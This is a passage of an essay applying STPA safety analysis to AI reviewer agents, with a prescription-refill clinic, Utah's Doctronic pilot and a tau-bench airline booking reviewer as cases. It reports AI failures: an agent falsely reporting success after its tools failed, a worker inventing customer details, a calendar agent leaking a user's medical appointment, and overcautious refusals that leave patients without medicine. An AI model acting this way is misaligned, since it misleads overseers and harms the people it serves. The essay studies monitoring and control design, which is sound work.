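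Measures against H-1 tend to make H-2 worse, and the argument over Utah's pilot has been about this trade-off. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, warning that patients who keep refilling without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate linking patients' failure to take their medicines to about 125,000 American deaths a year. A faster refill service could prevent only some of those deaths. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to friction in getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. Still, the state treats missed medicine as a danger to weigh against unsafe refills.

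### Pass one: the worker

The first pass treats the worker as the controller. The worker has three control actions: submit an order, cancel an order and message a patient. Each can be paired with four types of unsafe control action (UCA), giving 12 slots. The duration type doesn't apply because all three actions are momentary, so nine slots remain.

The 90 days in a 90-day order are a parameter of the order, not the duration of the command, because submitting the order takes only a moment. Leveson and Thomas put commands with too large or too small an amount under "provided", so a wrong quantity belongs there. Quantity can matter a good deal. For three drugs that reduce blood clotting, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants the first refill to cover only 30 days, although Doctronic's system can issue up to 90.

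The nine slots hold 12 UCAs. In the table below, W-1 to W-6 concern submitting, W-7 to W-9 cancelling, and W-10 to W-12 messaging.

| No. | Unsafe control action by the worker | Constraint on the worker | Who else enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| W-1 | Does not submit an order when a patient who still needs the medicine asks for a refill [H-2] | Must submit an order for every such request | Pharmacist |
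| W-2 | Submits an order when the patient's health, other medicines or test results rule out the drug, dose or quantity [H-1] | Must not submit an order that these rule out | Reviewer A |
| W-3 | Submits an order when the chart belongs to someone other than the patient asking [H-1, H-3] | Must use the chart of the patient asking | Reviewer B |
| W-4 | Submits an order when the prescriber has since changed or stopped the prescription [H-1] | Must work from the latest prescription | Reviewer B |
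| W-5 | Submits an order before the arrival of a pending test result that could change it [H-1] | Must mark the order as awaiting that result | Reviewer A |
| W-6 | Submits an order too late for review to finish before the supply ends [H-2] | Must submit early enough for review to finish | Pharmacist |
| W-7 | Does not cancel an open order when the prescriber has stopped the drug [H-1] | Must cancel the order | Pharmacist |
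| W-8 | Cancels an order when the patient still needs the medicine and has no other order for it [H-2] | Must not cancel in that case | Pharmacist |
| W-9 | Cancels an old order before its replacement is ready [H-2] | Must have the replacement ready first | Pharmacist |
| W-10 | Does not message a patient when a refill is on hold and the patient has to do something about it [H-2] | Must tell the patient what to do | Pharmacist |
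| W-11 | Messages a patient about a named medicine when someone else may read the message [H-3] | Must not name medicines in such messages | Gate |
| W-12 | Tells a patient that a refill is ready before the gate has released it [H-2] | Must wait for the release | Gate |

The worker keeps all 12 constraints, and the last column adds a second controller for each. Most of the inversions are mechanical, but W-5 is an exception. Inverting it directly would require the worker to wait for the result, and if the patient's tablets ran out during the wait, the worker would commit W-6. Because the worker has no action that avoids both dangers, the clinic lets it submit the order with a mark on it and passes the problem to a controller with more options.

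Only four of the 12 constraints went to the reviewers, because the reviewers see only orders. If the worker never submits an order (W-1), never cancels one (W-7) or never writes to the patient (W-10), they have nothing to inspect. Adding more reviewers of the same kind wouldn't help, because somebody has to look at the requests themselves. The pharmacist therefore gets a daily list of open requests, sorted by how many days of medicine each patient has left.

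In the first sketch, the worker sent messages straight to the patient, which is how W-11 could happen. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same danger with an example of an AI calendar agent that moves a meeting because it clashes with its user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, then emails the user's colleagues and reveals the reason. One remedy in the paper is to let the agent send only preapproved templates. The clinic adopts this remedy, so messages now go through the gate, which permits only a few fixed wordings with no medical details. The drawback is that the worker can no longer answer a patient's question in its own words.

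Cancellations need different treatment, because an urgent one shouldn't wait for approval. A cancellation stops the order immediately, and the pharmacist confirms it the same day.

A reviewer would need more detail than W-2 gives, and the Medical Board's letter supplies some. The Board argues that each refill calls for a fresh check of the dose, side effects, contraindications (reasons the patient should not take the drug), new interactions with other drugs, and whether the medicine still works. W-2 covers the first four but not the fifth, because a harmless tablet that has stopped working is not something the patient's health "rules out". The clinic therefore has to go back to step one and widen H-1 to cover a drug that no longer helps. The nine slots would not have revealed this gap, which came to light only because doctors had written down what they look for.

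### Why the worker's dangers are not enough

An analyst who stopped here would have a sensible checklist for each reviewer. Reviewer A would look for unsuitable drugs and pending results, and reviewer B for the wrong chart and old prescriptions. The policies that OpenAI and Anthropic give their reviewers are largely lists like this.

But the list covers only what the worker might do wrong, and a reviewer's decisions also affect patients. Suppose reviewer A returned every order it saw. It would satisfy both constraints assigned to it in pass one, because no unsuitable drug would get past it, but every patient would eventually run out of medicine.

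A milder version of this has happened in Utah. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months of the pilot, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. The physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious, or about 9% of all requests. When the AI recommended renewal, at least one of two physicians agreed 97% of the time, so doubtful renewals were rarer, at about 2% of all requests. The sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic.

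Slides from the State of Utah describe the system as "generally showing overcaution, which is good". Overcaution is good with respect to H-1. For H-2, it depends on whether those patients had enough tablets to last until a physician had reviewed their cases and found nothing wrong.

### Pass two: the reviewers

In pass two, each reviewer is a controller with three control actions. It can approve an order, return it to the worker for correction, or escalate it to the pharmacist. These actions are also momentary, so each reviewer has nine slots.

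| Slot | Reviewer A (clinical fit) | Reviewer B (identity and records) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve: not provided | A-1: does not approve when the order suits the patient and the supply is low [H-2] | B-1: does not approve when identity and records are in order and the supply is low [H-2] |
| Approve: provided | A-2: approves when the patient's health, other medicines or test results rule out the order [H-1] | B-2: approves when the request, chart and order are not all for the same person [H-1, H-3]<br>B-3: approves when the prescriber has since changed or stopped the prescription [H-1] |
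| Approve: wrong time or order | A-3: approves before the arrival of a pending laboratory result that could change the order [H-1] | B-4: approves before another clinic has answered a query about the patient's records [H-1] |
| Return: not provided | A-4: does not return an order when the worker could fix its clinical fault [H-2] | B-5: does not return an order when the worker could replace a wrong or old record [H-2] |
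| Return: provided | A-5: returns an order when the worker has already failed to fix it [H-2] | B-6: returns an order when the worker has already failed to get the record [H-2]<br>B-7: returns an order with another patient's details in the stated reason [H-3] |
| Return: wrong time or order | A-6: returns an order too late for the worker to fix it before the supply ends [H-2] | B-8: returns an order for correction after reviewer A has approved it [H-1] |
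| Escalate: not provided | A-7: does not escalate when releasing and withholding the medicine could both harm the patient [H-1, H-2] | B-9: does not escalate when two records conflict [H-1] |
| Escalate: provided | A-8: escalates when the order raises no clinical question, which delays urgent cases [H-2] | B-10: escalates when records differ only in a detail that can't affect the order [H-2] |
| Escalate: wrong time or order | A-9: escalates too late for the pharmacist to act before the supply ends [H-2] | B-11: escalates too late for the pharmacist to act before the supply ends [H-2] |

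Only four of the 20 UCAs (A-2, A-3, B-2 and B-3) repeat dangers from pass one. Twelve of the 20 can leave a patient without medicine.

Any clinician would recognise the danger of approving before a pending laboratory result arrives (A-3). But if the patient has only two tablets left, not approving is also hazardous, as with the nuclear plant's steam valve, so reviewer A needs a third option. If it escalates, the pharmacist can authorise a few days' supply to last until the result comes. Utah law already allows something close to this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's permission, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

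Repeatedly returning an order until the patient runs out is a less obvious danger, because each return can be reasonable. The worker leaves something out, the reviewer asks for it, and the worker tries again. A-5 and B-6 specify the context as the worker having already failed once, because the patient running out is the outcome. Neither reviewer can easily stop the loop, since each may have returned the order only once and not know about the other's return. The clinic therefore has the gate block a second return of any order, whichever reviewer made the first. A reviewer that still objects has to escalate.

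Conflicting records (B-9) are common enough that the Utah memorandum discusses how they arise. Doctronic's system checks a national database of dispensed prescriptions. When a hospital stops a drug, that decision may appear only in the hospital's notes, while the old prescription still looks active in the database. Each record looks normal by itself. Doctronic's agreement requires the system to query for a more recent prescription and escalate if the dose or schedule has changed. That should catch a changed dose, but a stopped drug may have no newer prescription to find. The agreement also has a broader rule that requires escalation when the AI detects "conflicting information", but the system can apply it to a stopped drug only if it has the hospital's notes or the patient mentions the change.

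The danger in B-7 exists only because there is a reviewer. Suppose reviewer B notices that the worker has opened the wrong chart and explains whose chart it is and what medication that person takes. Those details are then in the worker's context, and without the new limit on messages, the worker might repeat them to the patient.

The two reviewers work in parallel, and neither has authority over the other. Leveson and Thomas warn that this arrangement can diffuse responsibility, with each controller making assumptions about what the other does. At this clinic, reviewer A checks for interactions against a list of the patient's medicines, and the check is unreliable if the list is out of date. Pass two makes reviewer B responsible for the list and reviewer A responsible for the conclusions drawn from it. Running B before A would separate these duties more clearly, but every order would take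 longer.

### An order that changes after approval

B-8, in which reviewer B returns an order that reviewer A has already approved, reveals a gap in the whole design. Suppose the worker submits an order for 5 mg tablets, and reviewer A approves it. Reviewer B finds that the prescription record is old and returns the order. The worker fetches the latest record, sees that the dose is now 10 mg and edits the order to match. Reviewer B approves the new version. The gate now has one approval from each reviewer and releases 10 mg tablets, a dose that reviewer A never assessed.

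The same thing could happen without any return if the worker changed 30 tablets to 90 after both reviewers had finished. Pass one does not cover this because editing is not among the worker's three control actions.

Checking whether each system constraint has an owner reveals the missing duty. SC-1 applies to the order that the service *releases*, while the reviewers' duties apply to the order that they *inspect*, and no controller is responsible for making sure that the two are the same. Step four could also reveal the problem, since both approvals were correct when the reviewers gave them.

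The clinic gives the duty to the gate, which must compare the order it is about to release with the version each reviewer approved. If the patient, drug, dose or quantity differs, the gate blocks the release and both reviewers start again. The clinic also stops the worker from editing orders. To change an order, the worker must now submit a new one, which keeps the worker's control actions at three. The clinic keeps the gate's check because a programming error or another member of staff could still alter an order.

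### The duties

The two passes and the missing constraint reduce to 14 duties. The gate and the pharmacist are also controllers, and a full analysis would give each its own pass. A pharmacist with too many escalations, for example, could be as slow as any reviewer.

| Duty | Traces to | Information needed | If the information is absent | Holder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve only if the patient's health, other medicines and test results allow the order, and the drug still works | W-2, A-2 | Chart, current medicines list, test results, patient's account of effects | Return once, then escalate | Reviewer A |
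| Do not approve while a result that could change the order is pending; escalate if the supply may end first or if withholding is also dangerous | W-5, A-3, A-7 | Tests without results; days of supply left; risk of stopping suddenly | Escalate | Reviewer A |
| Return only clinical faults that the worker can fix, escalate other clinical problems, approve the rest | A-1, A-4, A-5, A-8 | What the worker can correct | Escalate | Reviewer A |
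| Approve only if the request, chart and order are for the same person | W-3, B-2 | Name, date of birth and record number on each | Escalate | Reviewer B |
| Approve only if the order matches the latest prescription, after all record queries have answers | W-4, B-3, B-4 | Latest entry from each known prescriber, with its date | Return once, then escalate | Reviewer B |
| Return only records that the worker can replace, escalate conflicts that could affect the order, approve the rest | B-1, B-5, B-6, B-9, B-10 | Both records, with dates and sources | Escalate and name the missing record | Reviewer B |
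| Keep other patients' details out of the reason for a return | B-7 | Whose details these are | Give no details | Reviewer B |
| Release only the exact order that both reviewers approved, or that the pharmacist authorised | SC-1, B-8 | The version each of them approved | Block, and send the order back for review | Gate |
| Block a second return of the same order | A-5, B-6 | Record of earlier returns | Block the return | Gate |
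| Permit only fixed messages, to contact details the patient has confirmed | W-11 | Confirmed contact details | Block, and add the patient to the pharmacist's list | Gate |
| Permit a "ready" message only after release | W-12 | Record of the release | Block | Gate |
| Work through open requests, shortest supply first, and contact patients whose refill is on hold | W-1, W-6, W-10, A-1, A-6, A-9, B-1, B-11 | All open requests, with days of supply left | Assume the supply has run out | Pharmacist |
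| Confirm every cancellation, and that the patient has a replacement if they need one | W-8, W-9 | Reason for cancelling; the patient's other orders | Ask the prescriber | Pharmacist |
| Cancel open orders for a drug that a prescriber has stopped | W-7 | Prescribers' notices that they have stopped a drug | Ask the patient at collection | Pharmacist |

The column for absent information is the easiest to leave out, but an AI agent with no rule for missing information may improvise. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long healthcare tasks, includes a case in which an agent's tool kept failing because of a formatting problem. The agent kept retrying, then concluded that it must "operate without" tools and falsely reported success. It could have reported the failure and escalated.

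Rules for missing information that look safe can also make another hazard more likely. Under the agreement, if Doctronic's AI cannot identify a patient or read the details of a prescription, it apologises and gives the patient an email address for technical support. This protects well against H-1 and H-3 but leaves the patient without medicine. Patients can ask for a physician at any point, but this helps only those who think to ask.

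Utah's officials faced the same choice on a larger scale when they considered what should happen if Doctronic couldn't access a patient's full medical record. A strict rule would have allowed a renewal only with that record or after a free video appointment. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy noted that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and feared that the rule would most harm the people the pilot was supposed to help. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records and ask those who decline why. For certain riskier drugs, it wanted laboratory values on file before any release. So the entries in this column are policy decisions about which hazard to risk. STPA shows that somebody has to make them, but the clinic's "escalate" is only one possible answer, and it works only as long as the pharmacist can keep up.

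### Reviewer B's instruction

Reviewer B's four rows convert into an instruction short enough to fit in a prompt:

> You check identity and records. Another reviewer checks whether the medicine suits the patient. Approve an order only if the request, the chart and the order show the same name, date of birth and record number, and the drug and dose match the latest entry from every known prescriber. Wait for answers to any open record queries before approving. If the worker has attached a wrong or old record and can get the right one, return the order once and name the record you need. Never include another patient's details. Escalate to the pharmacist if two records disagree about the drug, the dose or whether the patient should still take it. Do not choose the record that seems more likely to be right. Also escalate if identity details are missing or a record is unavailable, and name what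 is missing. A missing record is not evidence that nothing has changed. Ignore differences that cannot affect the order, such as an old address. If you notice a serious danger outside these checks, escalate it.

The usual alternative is "check that this order is safe". An order might be for 20 mg of a common drug when the dispensing data show 20 mg but last week's hospital letter shows 10 mg. Both are ordinary doses, so a reviewer with the short instruction could find nothing wrong and approve the order. Or it might notice the letter and decide for itself which record to believe. With the derived instruction, the disagreement between the records is a reason to escalate.

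If both reviewers received the short instruction, they would probably both check the dose, because it is the most obviously medical part of the order, and perhaps neither would check whose chart it was. They also couldn't tell from the word "safe" that a delay can do harm.

The longer instruction is also easier to test. A tester can give reviewer B two conflicting records and see whether it escalates, or withhold a record and see whether it approves anyway. The shorter instruction specifies no behaviour that a tester could check this way.

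A reviewer that checks only names and dates might approve a plainly lethal dose because checking doses is someone else's job. The instruction's final sentence guards against this. It traces to H-1 in general, not to any of the 20 UCAs, and it brings back a little of the vagueness that the rest of the instruction removes.

Doctronic's agreement contains both kinds of instruction. It gives the AI that handles the renewal specific duties, including eight topics to cover with each patient, such as allergies and drug interactions. A single line covers the AI reviewer, a language model that judges all patient interactions for "quality assurance and safety monitoring". The prompt the company uses may well be more detailed.

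An experienced pharmacist could have written much of reviewer B's instruction without any formal method. The agreement already includes identity checks, a search for newer prescriptions and escalation of conflicts, though it doesn't mention STPA. The pharmacist would be less likely to think of the duties that come from the review process itself, such as allowing only one return per order, keeping other patients' details out of the explanation, and making sure the gate releases the same order the reviewers approved.

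## Why a reviewer with the right duties can still fail

A reviewer agent with perfect instructions can still approve the wrong thing. In step four of STPA, analysts look for the loss scenarios that explain such failures.

In Leveson and Thomas's airliner brake example, Autobrake must brake during the landing roll if the crew has armed the BSCU. If the wheels start to skid after landing and the anti-skid function begins to pulse the brakes, the wheel speed signal may briefly drop to zero. Autobrake treats zero speed as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, so it gives no brake command while the aircraft is still rolling.

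No component fails in this scenario. The sensor reading is correct, and the rule is reasonable for an aircraft that isn't skidding. Leveson and Thomas say the most common mistake in step four is to list single causes, such as "wheel speed sensor failure", which hides how several factors combine. An engineer with only that list might fit a better sensor, but this scenario calls for a different fix, such as a rule that a momentary zero does not count as a stop.

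### Tracing one wrong approval

The same search works for an AI reviewer. Suppose an airline has a worker agent that handles customer service and can change bookings, and a reviewer agent that approves or rejects each change. The worker must verify a customer's identity before changing anything, so one of the reviewer's UCAs is approving a change when nobody has verified the customer. The setting comes from tau-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) used tau-bench to measure what happens when a reviewer checks each action.

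The reviewer's decision rule may be wrong. In an example from Leveson and Thomas, the crew is warned of a BSCU fault but leaves the unit switched on because the operating procedures never mention switching it off. A booking reviewer whose rule is "the request must include a customer number" would approve any request with a number in it. Rules also go out of date. If the airline gives the worker a new refund tool and the rule lists only the old tools, refunds made with the new one go through unchecked.

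Bad rules can also make a reviewer block valid actions. Sah and colleagues found that their reviewers often confused the tools for identifying a customer, which the worker may always use, with the tools for changing a booking. If a reviewer blocks a lookup because the customer is not yet verified, the worker can't verify the customer. The reviewer therefore also needs a rule specifying which actions require a verified identity and what counts as verification, and somebody has to recheck that rule whenever the worker gets a new tool.

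Even a good rule fails if the information behind it is wrong, late or missing. For example, autobrake might never receive the signal that the aircraft has touched down. Leveson and Thomas list possible causes: the wheels skim over a wet runway without spinning up, a filter delays the signal, a crosswind landing produces conflicting signals, or a sensor fails. They tell analysts to keep looking until they find causes like these, because replacing the sensor wouldn't help if the wheels hadn't spun up on a wet runway.

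In one of the shop tasks, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to give personal details. The worker looked up a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, the shop's system accepted this, and the worker completed the task. That run had no reviewer. A reviewer would have seen a correctly formed lookup and, without access to the conversation, could not have known that the customer never gave that name. The reviewer's feedback must therefore include a record of where every name or number came from. Sah and colleagues would have program code check each one against that record.

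A controller that has just started may also have the wrong information. TCAS, the system that warns pilots of a possible collision, starts with values that assume the aircraft is on the ground. Leveson and Thomas point out that pilots can restart it in the air, where those values may be wrong. A reviewer agent that restarts halfway through a conversation has a similar problem if it takes an empty history to mean that nothing has gone wrong. It should treat every customer as unverified until it has reread the record.

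The people who maintain a reviewer also need feedback. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) retells the history of Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which a lead agent sends other agents out to search. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing, which records what each part of the system does. If a reviewer's log contains only its verdicts, its developers will also be unable to tell why it failed. The log also has to show what information the reviewer had when it reached each verdict.

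In the wheel speed case, the information was correct and on time, but Autobrake misread it. A booking reviewer could similarly misread a successful lookup, which proves that an account exists but not that it belongs to the person in the conversation. So the designers have to write down what each piece of evidence proves. Engineers can inspect Autobrake's code to see whether it follows such a rule, but reading a language model's prompt doesn't give them the same assurance. The designers therefore also need test cases in which true information points to the wrong conclusion.

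Another controller may give the reviewer a bad order. For example, a supervising agent might tell it to approve everything in a queue because those customers are already verified, when they are not. In STPA, that order is a UCA of the supervisor, and the analyst goes back to step three to record it. The supervisor then gets its own constraint that it must not waive a check without evidence that somebody has done it. The reviewer needs a list of who may give it orders and about what, and it should treat anything else it reads as information to check.

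Some changes to a controller don't look like orders. Leveson and Thomas mention aircraft that receive new software over the internet without involving the pilots or even the airline's maintenance staff. A company that rents its reviewer's model from an AI developer could be in the same position. The company needs notice of every change to the model and a set of test cases to rerun each time.

### Correct decisions that have no effect

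The reviewer may also correctly reject a change and still fail to stop it. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the BSCU sends the brake command, but an earlier command has switched the brakes to an alternate mode that bypasses the BSCU.

In Sah and colleagues' experiment, the worker could revise a rejected action, with up to three attempts in a turn. If the reviewer rejected all three, the software carried out the last version anyway so that the conversation could continue. This happened in 28 episodes, and each time the reviewer had given the same reason for all three rejections. Only one of the 28 ended with the task completed. Repeating a rejection achieved very little, which supports the refill clinic's limit of one return per order. A real airline would want a rejection to stand by default until the worker fixes the problem or a person decides.

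A controller may also wrongly assume that its last command worked. Suppose the reviewer tells the worker to ask the customer for a passport number. When the next request arrives, the reviewer may proceed as if the worker had asked and the customer had answered. It should approve the request only when it has the passport number.

Commands can also take effect too late. Leveson and Thomas describe a maintenance worker on a military aircraft who set a mechanical interlock to hold the bomb bay door open while working in its path. People in the cockpit then commanded the door to close. It stayed open until the worker released the interlock several hours later, then closed and killed the worker. An approval delayed by a booking system outage can likewise take effect after the customer's plans may have changed, so approvals need an expiry time.

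### Starting from four broad scenarios

Step four is less orderly than step three, and beginners often get stuck on it. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, proposes starting with a small number of broad scenarios and looking for solutions to those. The analyst adds detail only where no broad solution turns up. Each scenario specifies which part of the control loop worked and which did not. For the booking reviewer, the scenarios and some possible solutions might be:

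| Where the problem is | Broad scenario | Possible solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The record correctly shows an unverified customer, and the reviewer approves the change | Make the reviewer cite the evidence of identity before it can approve |
| Feedback | The customer is unverified, but the record shows them as verified | Mark a customer as verified only after the details they gave match the account |
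| Path from reviewer to booking system | The reviewer rejects the change, but the rejection never arrives | Make no change until an approval arrives |
| Booking system | The rejection arrives, and the system makes the change anyway | Remove any rule that accepts a change after repeated rejections |

To refine the scenario in the top row, the analyst asks why a reviewer with correct information would make this decision. The quick method is to ask people who know the system, which Thomas says took less than 15 minutes on one real project. The thorough method is to go through a general model of a controller, examining its responsibilities, its decision rule, its process model, the way it interprets information, the mode it is in, and any other input that could override the correct one. The four types from step three also apply to feedback, which can be absent, wrong, mistimed, or of the wrong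 duration.

Thomas applies the top row's scenario to the Mars Polar Lander. The touchdown sensor correctly shows that the lander is in the air, but the software still shuts off the engines. This scenario makes it easy to see that the software needed a rule never to shut off the engines unless the landing signal is active at that moment. The real software had no such rule, and the safety assessment, which relied on failure-based methods, missed the need for one. However, it is much easier to write the right scenario after learning how the spacecraft was lost.

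By 2024, people had been trying the procedure for eight years, on projects at Google, Qualcomm, the US Army and elsewhere. Thomas, who invented it, reports that it found overlooked causes every time. But it has more rules and takes longer to learn, and Thomas isn't sure whether it takes longer to carry out. These reports all come from the inventor, and a second look at a complicated system would probably find something new with any method.

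### Several reviewers at once

When there are several reviewers, some failures can't be attributed to any one of them. Leveson and Thomas warn about this kind of diffused responsibility. Similarly, the US Federal Aviation Administration makes pilots and their airline's operations centre equally responsible for certain decisions about a flight. Leveson and Thomas say that unless somebody divides the responsibilities carefully, confusion over who is deciding can lead to accidents, and that this has happened.

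Two booking reviewers that must both approve every change could each leave the check of the customer's identity to the other. Separate duties, like those of the refill clinic's reviewers, reduce this danger, but only while both reviewers are running. On Air France flight 447, the autopilot switched off when ice blocked a speed probe. The fly-by-wire system, which turns the pilots' inputs into movements of the aircraft, kept working but changed to a mode that no longer protected against a stall. A crew in that situation needs to know which protections remain. Likewise, if one reviewer times out, the software must withhold approval or pass that reviewer's duties to someone else, and alert the person in charge.

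STPA originally gave analysts little guidance on coordination. *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (Johnson, 2017) added steps for examining how controllers that depend on each other can together produce an unsafe command. The extension, STPA-Coordination, has four cases of flawed coordination and nine elements to check, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding.

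Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML*, stress that coordination is not the same as communication. Two reviewers could share every finding and still each leave the decision to the other. Pennington and colleagues spent 54 hours modeling the case of a "loyal wingman", a drone that accompanies a crewed aircraft, in engineering software. Pennington, Johnson and colleagues (2025) later applied the STPA-Coordination extension to teams of people and autonomous systems in *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination*, published in the journal *Safety Science*.

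*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies the extension to a Norwegian military course. Trainees alternated between the roles of mission operator and vehicle operator while managing up to three drones. They sometimes couldn't tell whether a message was an order or a remark from an equal, which delayed their tasks. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes came so often that trainees missed other cues.

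AI reviewers could have both problems. If one reviewer writes "identity looks fine", another might read that as an observation or as a final decision. Reviewers should therefore label each message as one or the other, and the design should specify whose verdict on identity counts. Too many alerts are more likely to overwhelm the person who handles escalations than the AI reviewers, so the software should group all escalations about a booking into one case.

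These are sensible requirements, but the drone study is weak evidence for the method that produced them. Observers had already recorded coordination problems on the course, and those observations prompted the analysis. Stensrud and colleagues did not compare the results with those of ordinary STPA, so it's unclear what the extension added.

### Shared blind spots

Good coordination doesn't help if every reviewer makes the same mistake. Two reviewers with the same model, prompt and information use the same decision rule, read evidence the same way and have the same gaps in their knowledge. An analyst can compare their loss scenarios. If one cause would defeat both reviewers, they amount to a single safeguard against it. Switching one to a different model may change how it reads evidence, but it wouldn't give either reviewer a record of where a customer number came from.

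In the experiment by Sah and colleagues, the worker and reviewer could easily share blind spots, because each run with a reviewer used a single model to plan, carry out and review the work, with different instructions for each role. Many of the violations were details that the worker had made up, and the reviewer often failed to stop these. Because no run paired a worker with a reviewer built on a different model, the results can't show how many of these misses came from a shared blind spot and how many from missing information. Sah and colleagues suggest that future work could combine a small worker with a larger reviewer.

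The study's own checking had a mild form of the same problem. A fixed program labelled the violations, but the second opinion came from GPT-OSS-20B, one of the two models under test.

### The verifier tax

Catch rates for AI reviewers vary with the task, from 89% in Anthropic's test with dangerous commands to less than 4% in the test on agent instruction files. Sah and colleagues asked whether a worker with a reviewer gets its tasks done safely, which a catch rate doesn't measure.

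The experiment used 50 airline tasks and 115 shop tasks from tau-bench, with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Each model first worked alone, then with a planning step and a reviewer that applied general checks. The third arrangement added the company's written policy to the reviewer's prompt. Running every task three times for each model and arrangement gave 2,970 episodes.

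A task counted as complete if the company's database ended up in the correct state. It counted as safely complete if the worker also committed no violations. A violation meant changing something before verifying the customer's identity, making an irreversible transaction without the customer's explicit confirmation, or making up details such as a customer number. Each cell below gives the percentage of tasks completed, then the percentage completed safely.

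| Model and tasks | No reviewer | Reviewer with general checks | Reviewer with written policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 / 0.0 | 25.3 / 0.7 | 23.3 / 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 / 0.0 | 20.0 / 0.0 | 21.5 / 0.6 |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 / 0.7 | 26.0 / 5.3 | 25.3 / 4.7 |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 / 2.6 | 5.5 / 4.4 | 5.5 / 2.9 |

Reviewers made little difference to how many tasks the workers completed, and almost all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed tasks involved a violation with or without a reviewer. The clearest improvement was for GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks, where safe completions rose from 0.7% to about 5%, or from one episode in 150 to seven or eight. Some of that rise may be due to the planning step, which was added at the same time as the reviewer.

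Sah and colleagues use "verifier tax" for the extra processing that review requires. Workers with reviewers used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as workers without them. Sah and colleagues call the difference between blocking unsafe actions and completing tasks safely the "safety-capability gap". Other researchers have since used "verifier tax" for that gap too.

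The gap looks striking because Sah and colleagues also report that GPT-OSS-20B, as a reviewer, intercepted 94.1% of the worker's non-compliant actions in the shop. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where about 97% of the shop tasks that the model completed with the written policy still involved a violation. Sah and colleagues point out that after a worker was stopped three times, its last attempt went through automatically, but this happened in only 28 episodes across the experiment. They also base this model's rate of recovery from safety rejections in the shop on three cases, which seems far too few for a reviewer that was stopping nearly everything. The interception rate and the count of violations probably measure different things, and the violations probably include many made-up details that the reviewer never recognised as a problem.

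Their explanation is that workers can't recover from a rejection. They report that the worker failed to find a safe alternative in nearly 85% of interventions. But workers failed most tasks even without a rejection. Episodes with no rejections or tool errors succeeded 21.3% of the time, compared with 18.7% for episodes with only rejections. Success rates were lower with tool errors, at 13.1% when they occurred alone and 7.7% when the episode also had a rejection. These figures suggest that rejections alone were not the main reason tasks failed, but all four include unsafe successes, so they don't show that workers recovered safely.

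Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. They note that the evidence for the verifier tax comes from this one study and needs independent replication, and they give it the lowest of the four grades on GRADE, a scale developed for medical research. The two models are much weaker than the best agents available in late 2026, which might complete many more of the tasks and make better use of a rejection. The exact percentages are therefore of little use for judging a current product, but it is still useful to measure safe completion separately from blocked actions for any product.

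The written policy did not increase safe completions, which matters here because it is the part of the experiment closest to an instruction derived with STPA. The worker already had the policy in its prompt in all three arrangements, and the last arrangement also gave it to the reviewer. Sah and colleagues say that giving the reviewer the policy reduced needless rejections but did not help workers recover.

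In one airline task, the worker tried to change a flight without checking who the customer was. The reviewer rejected the change but also explained that the worker must first verify the customer's identity with a passport number, or an email address and postcode. The worker then asked for the details and completed the task safely. A reviewer's duties should therefore include naming the missing step whenever it rejects something, and the worker needs a duty to carry out that step before it tries again.

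## Which duties belong to code, to a model or to a person

A reviewer agent stopped that flight change because nobody had verified the customer. A few lines of code could have done the same by checking for a record of the verification. STPA would produce the same duty in either case, so after an analyst lists the duties, somebody still has to decide whether code, a model or a person will carry out each one.

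### From a calendar leak to two rules

Doshi and colleagues work through this choice for the calendar agent that revealed a medical appointment. The agent resolves clashes whenever its user edits the calendar, and it has tools to list events, change an event and send an email. The appointment clashed with a meeting with a colleague, Bob, and the user had agreed only to move the meeting. No attacker is involved, and all three tools work properly.

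The analyst first identifies the people the agent affects and what they value. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely news, so the possible losses include a leak of private information and attendees finding out late. The analyst then looks for behaviour that could cause each loss, decides which losses are worth addressing, and writes a requirement for each one chosen. A language model can try to follow these requirements, but a program can't check them because nobody has defined "private" or "promptly" for it. Doshi and colleagues therefore translate the requirements into rules about data and tools.

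| Requirement | Rule that code can check | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about a change give only essential details, and no private information unless the user authorises it | An event's details are private to anyone not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. No email may contain details that are private to its recipient | Information flow (where data may go) |
| The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | One email to every attendee must directly follow each change | Ordering (which action must follow which) |

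The information-flow rule doesn't require anyone to recognise that the appointment is embarrassing. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so nothing about it may reach him, whether it is a clinic visit or a haircut. This makes the rule somewhat overprotective, since the agent can't mention even a harmless clash without asking the user.

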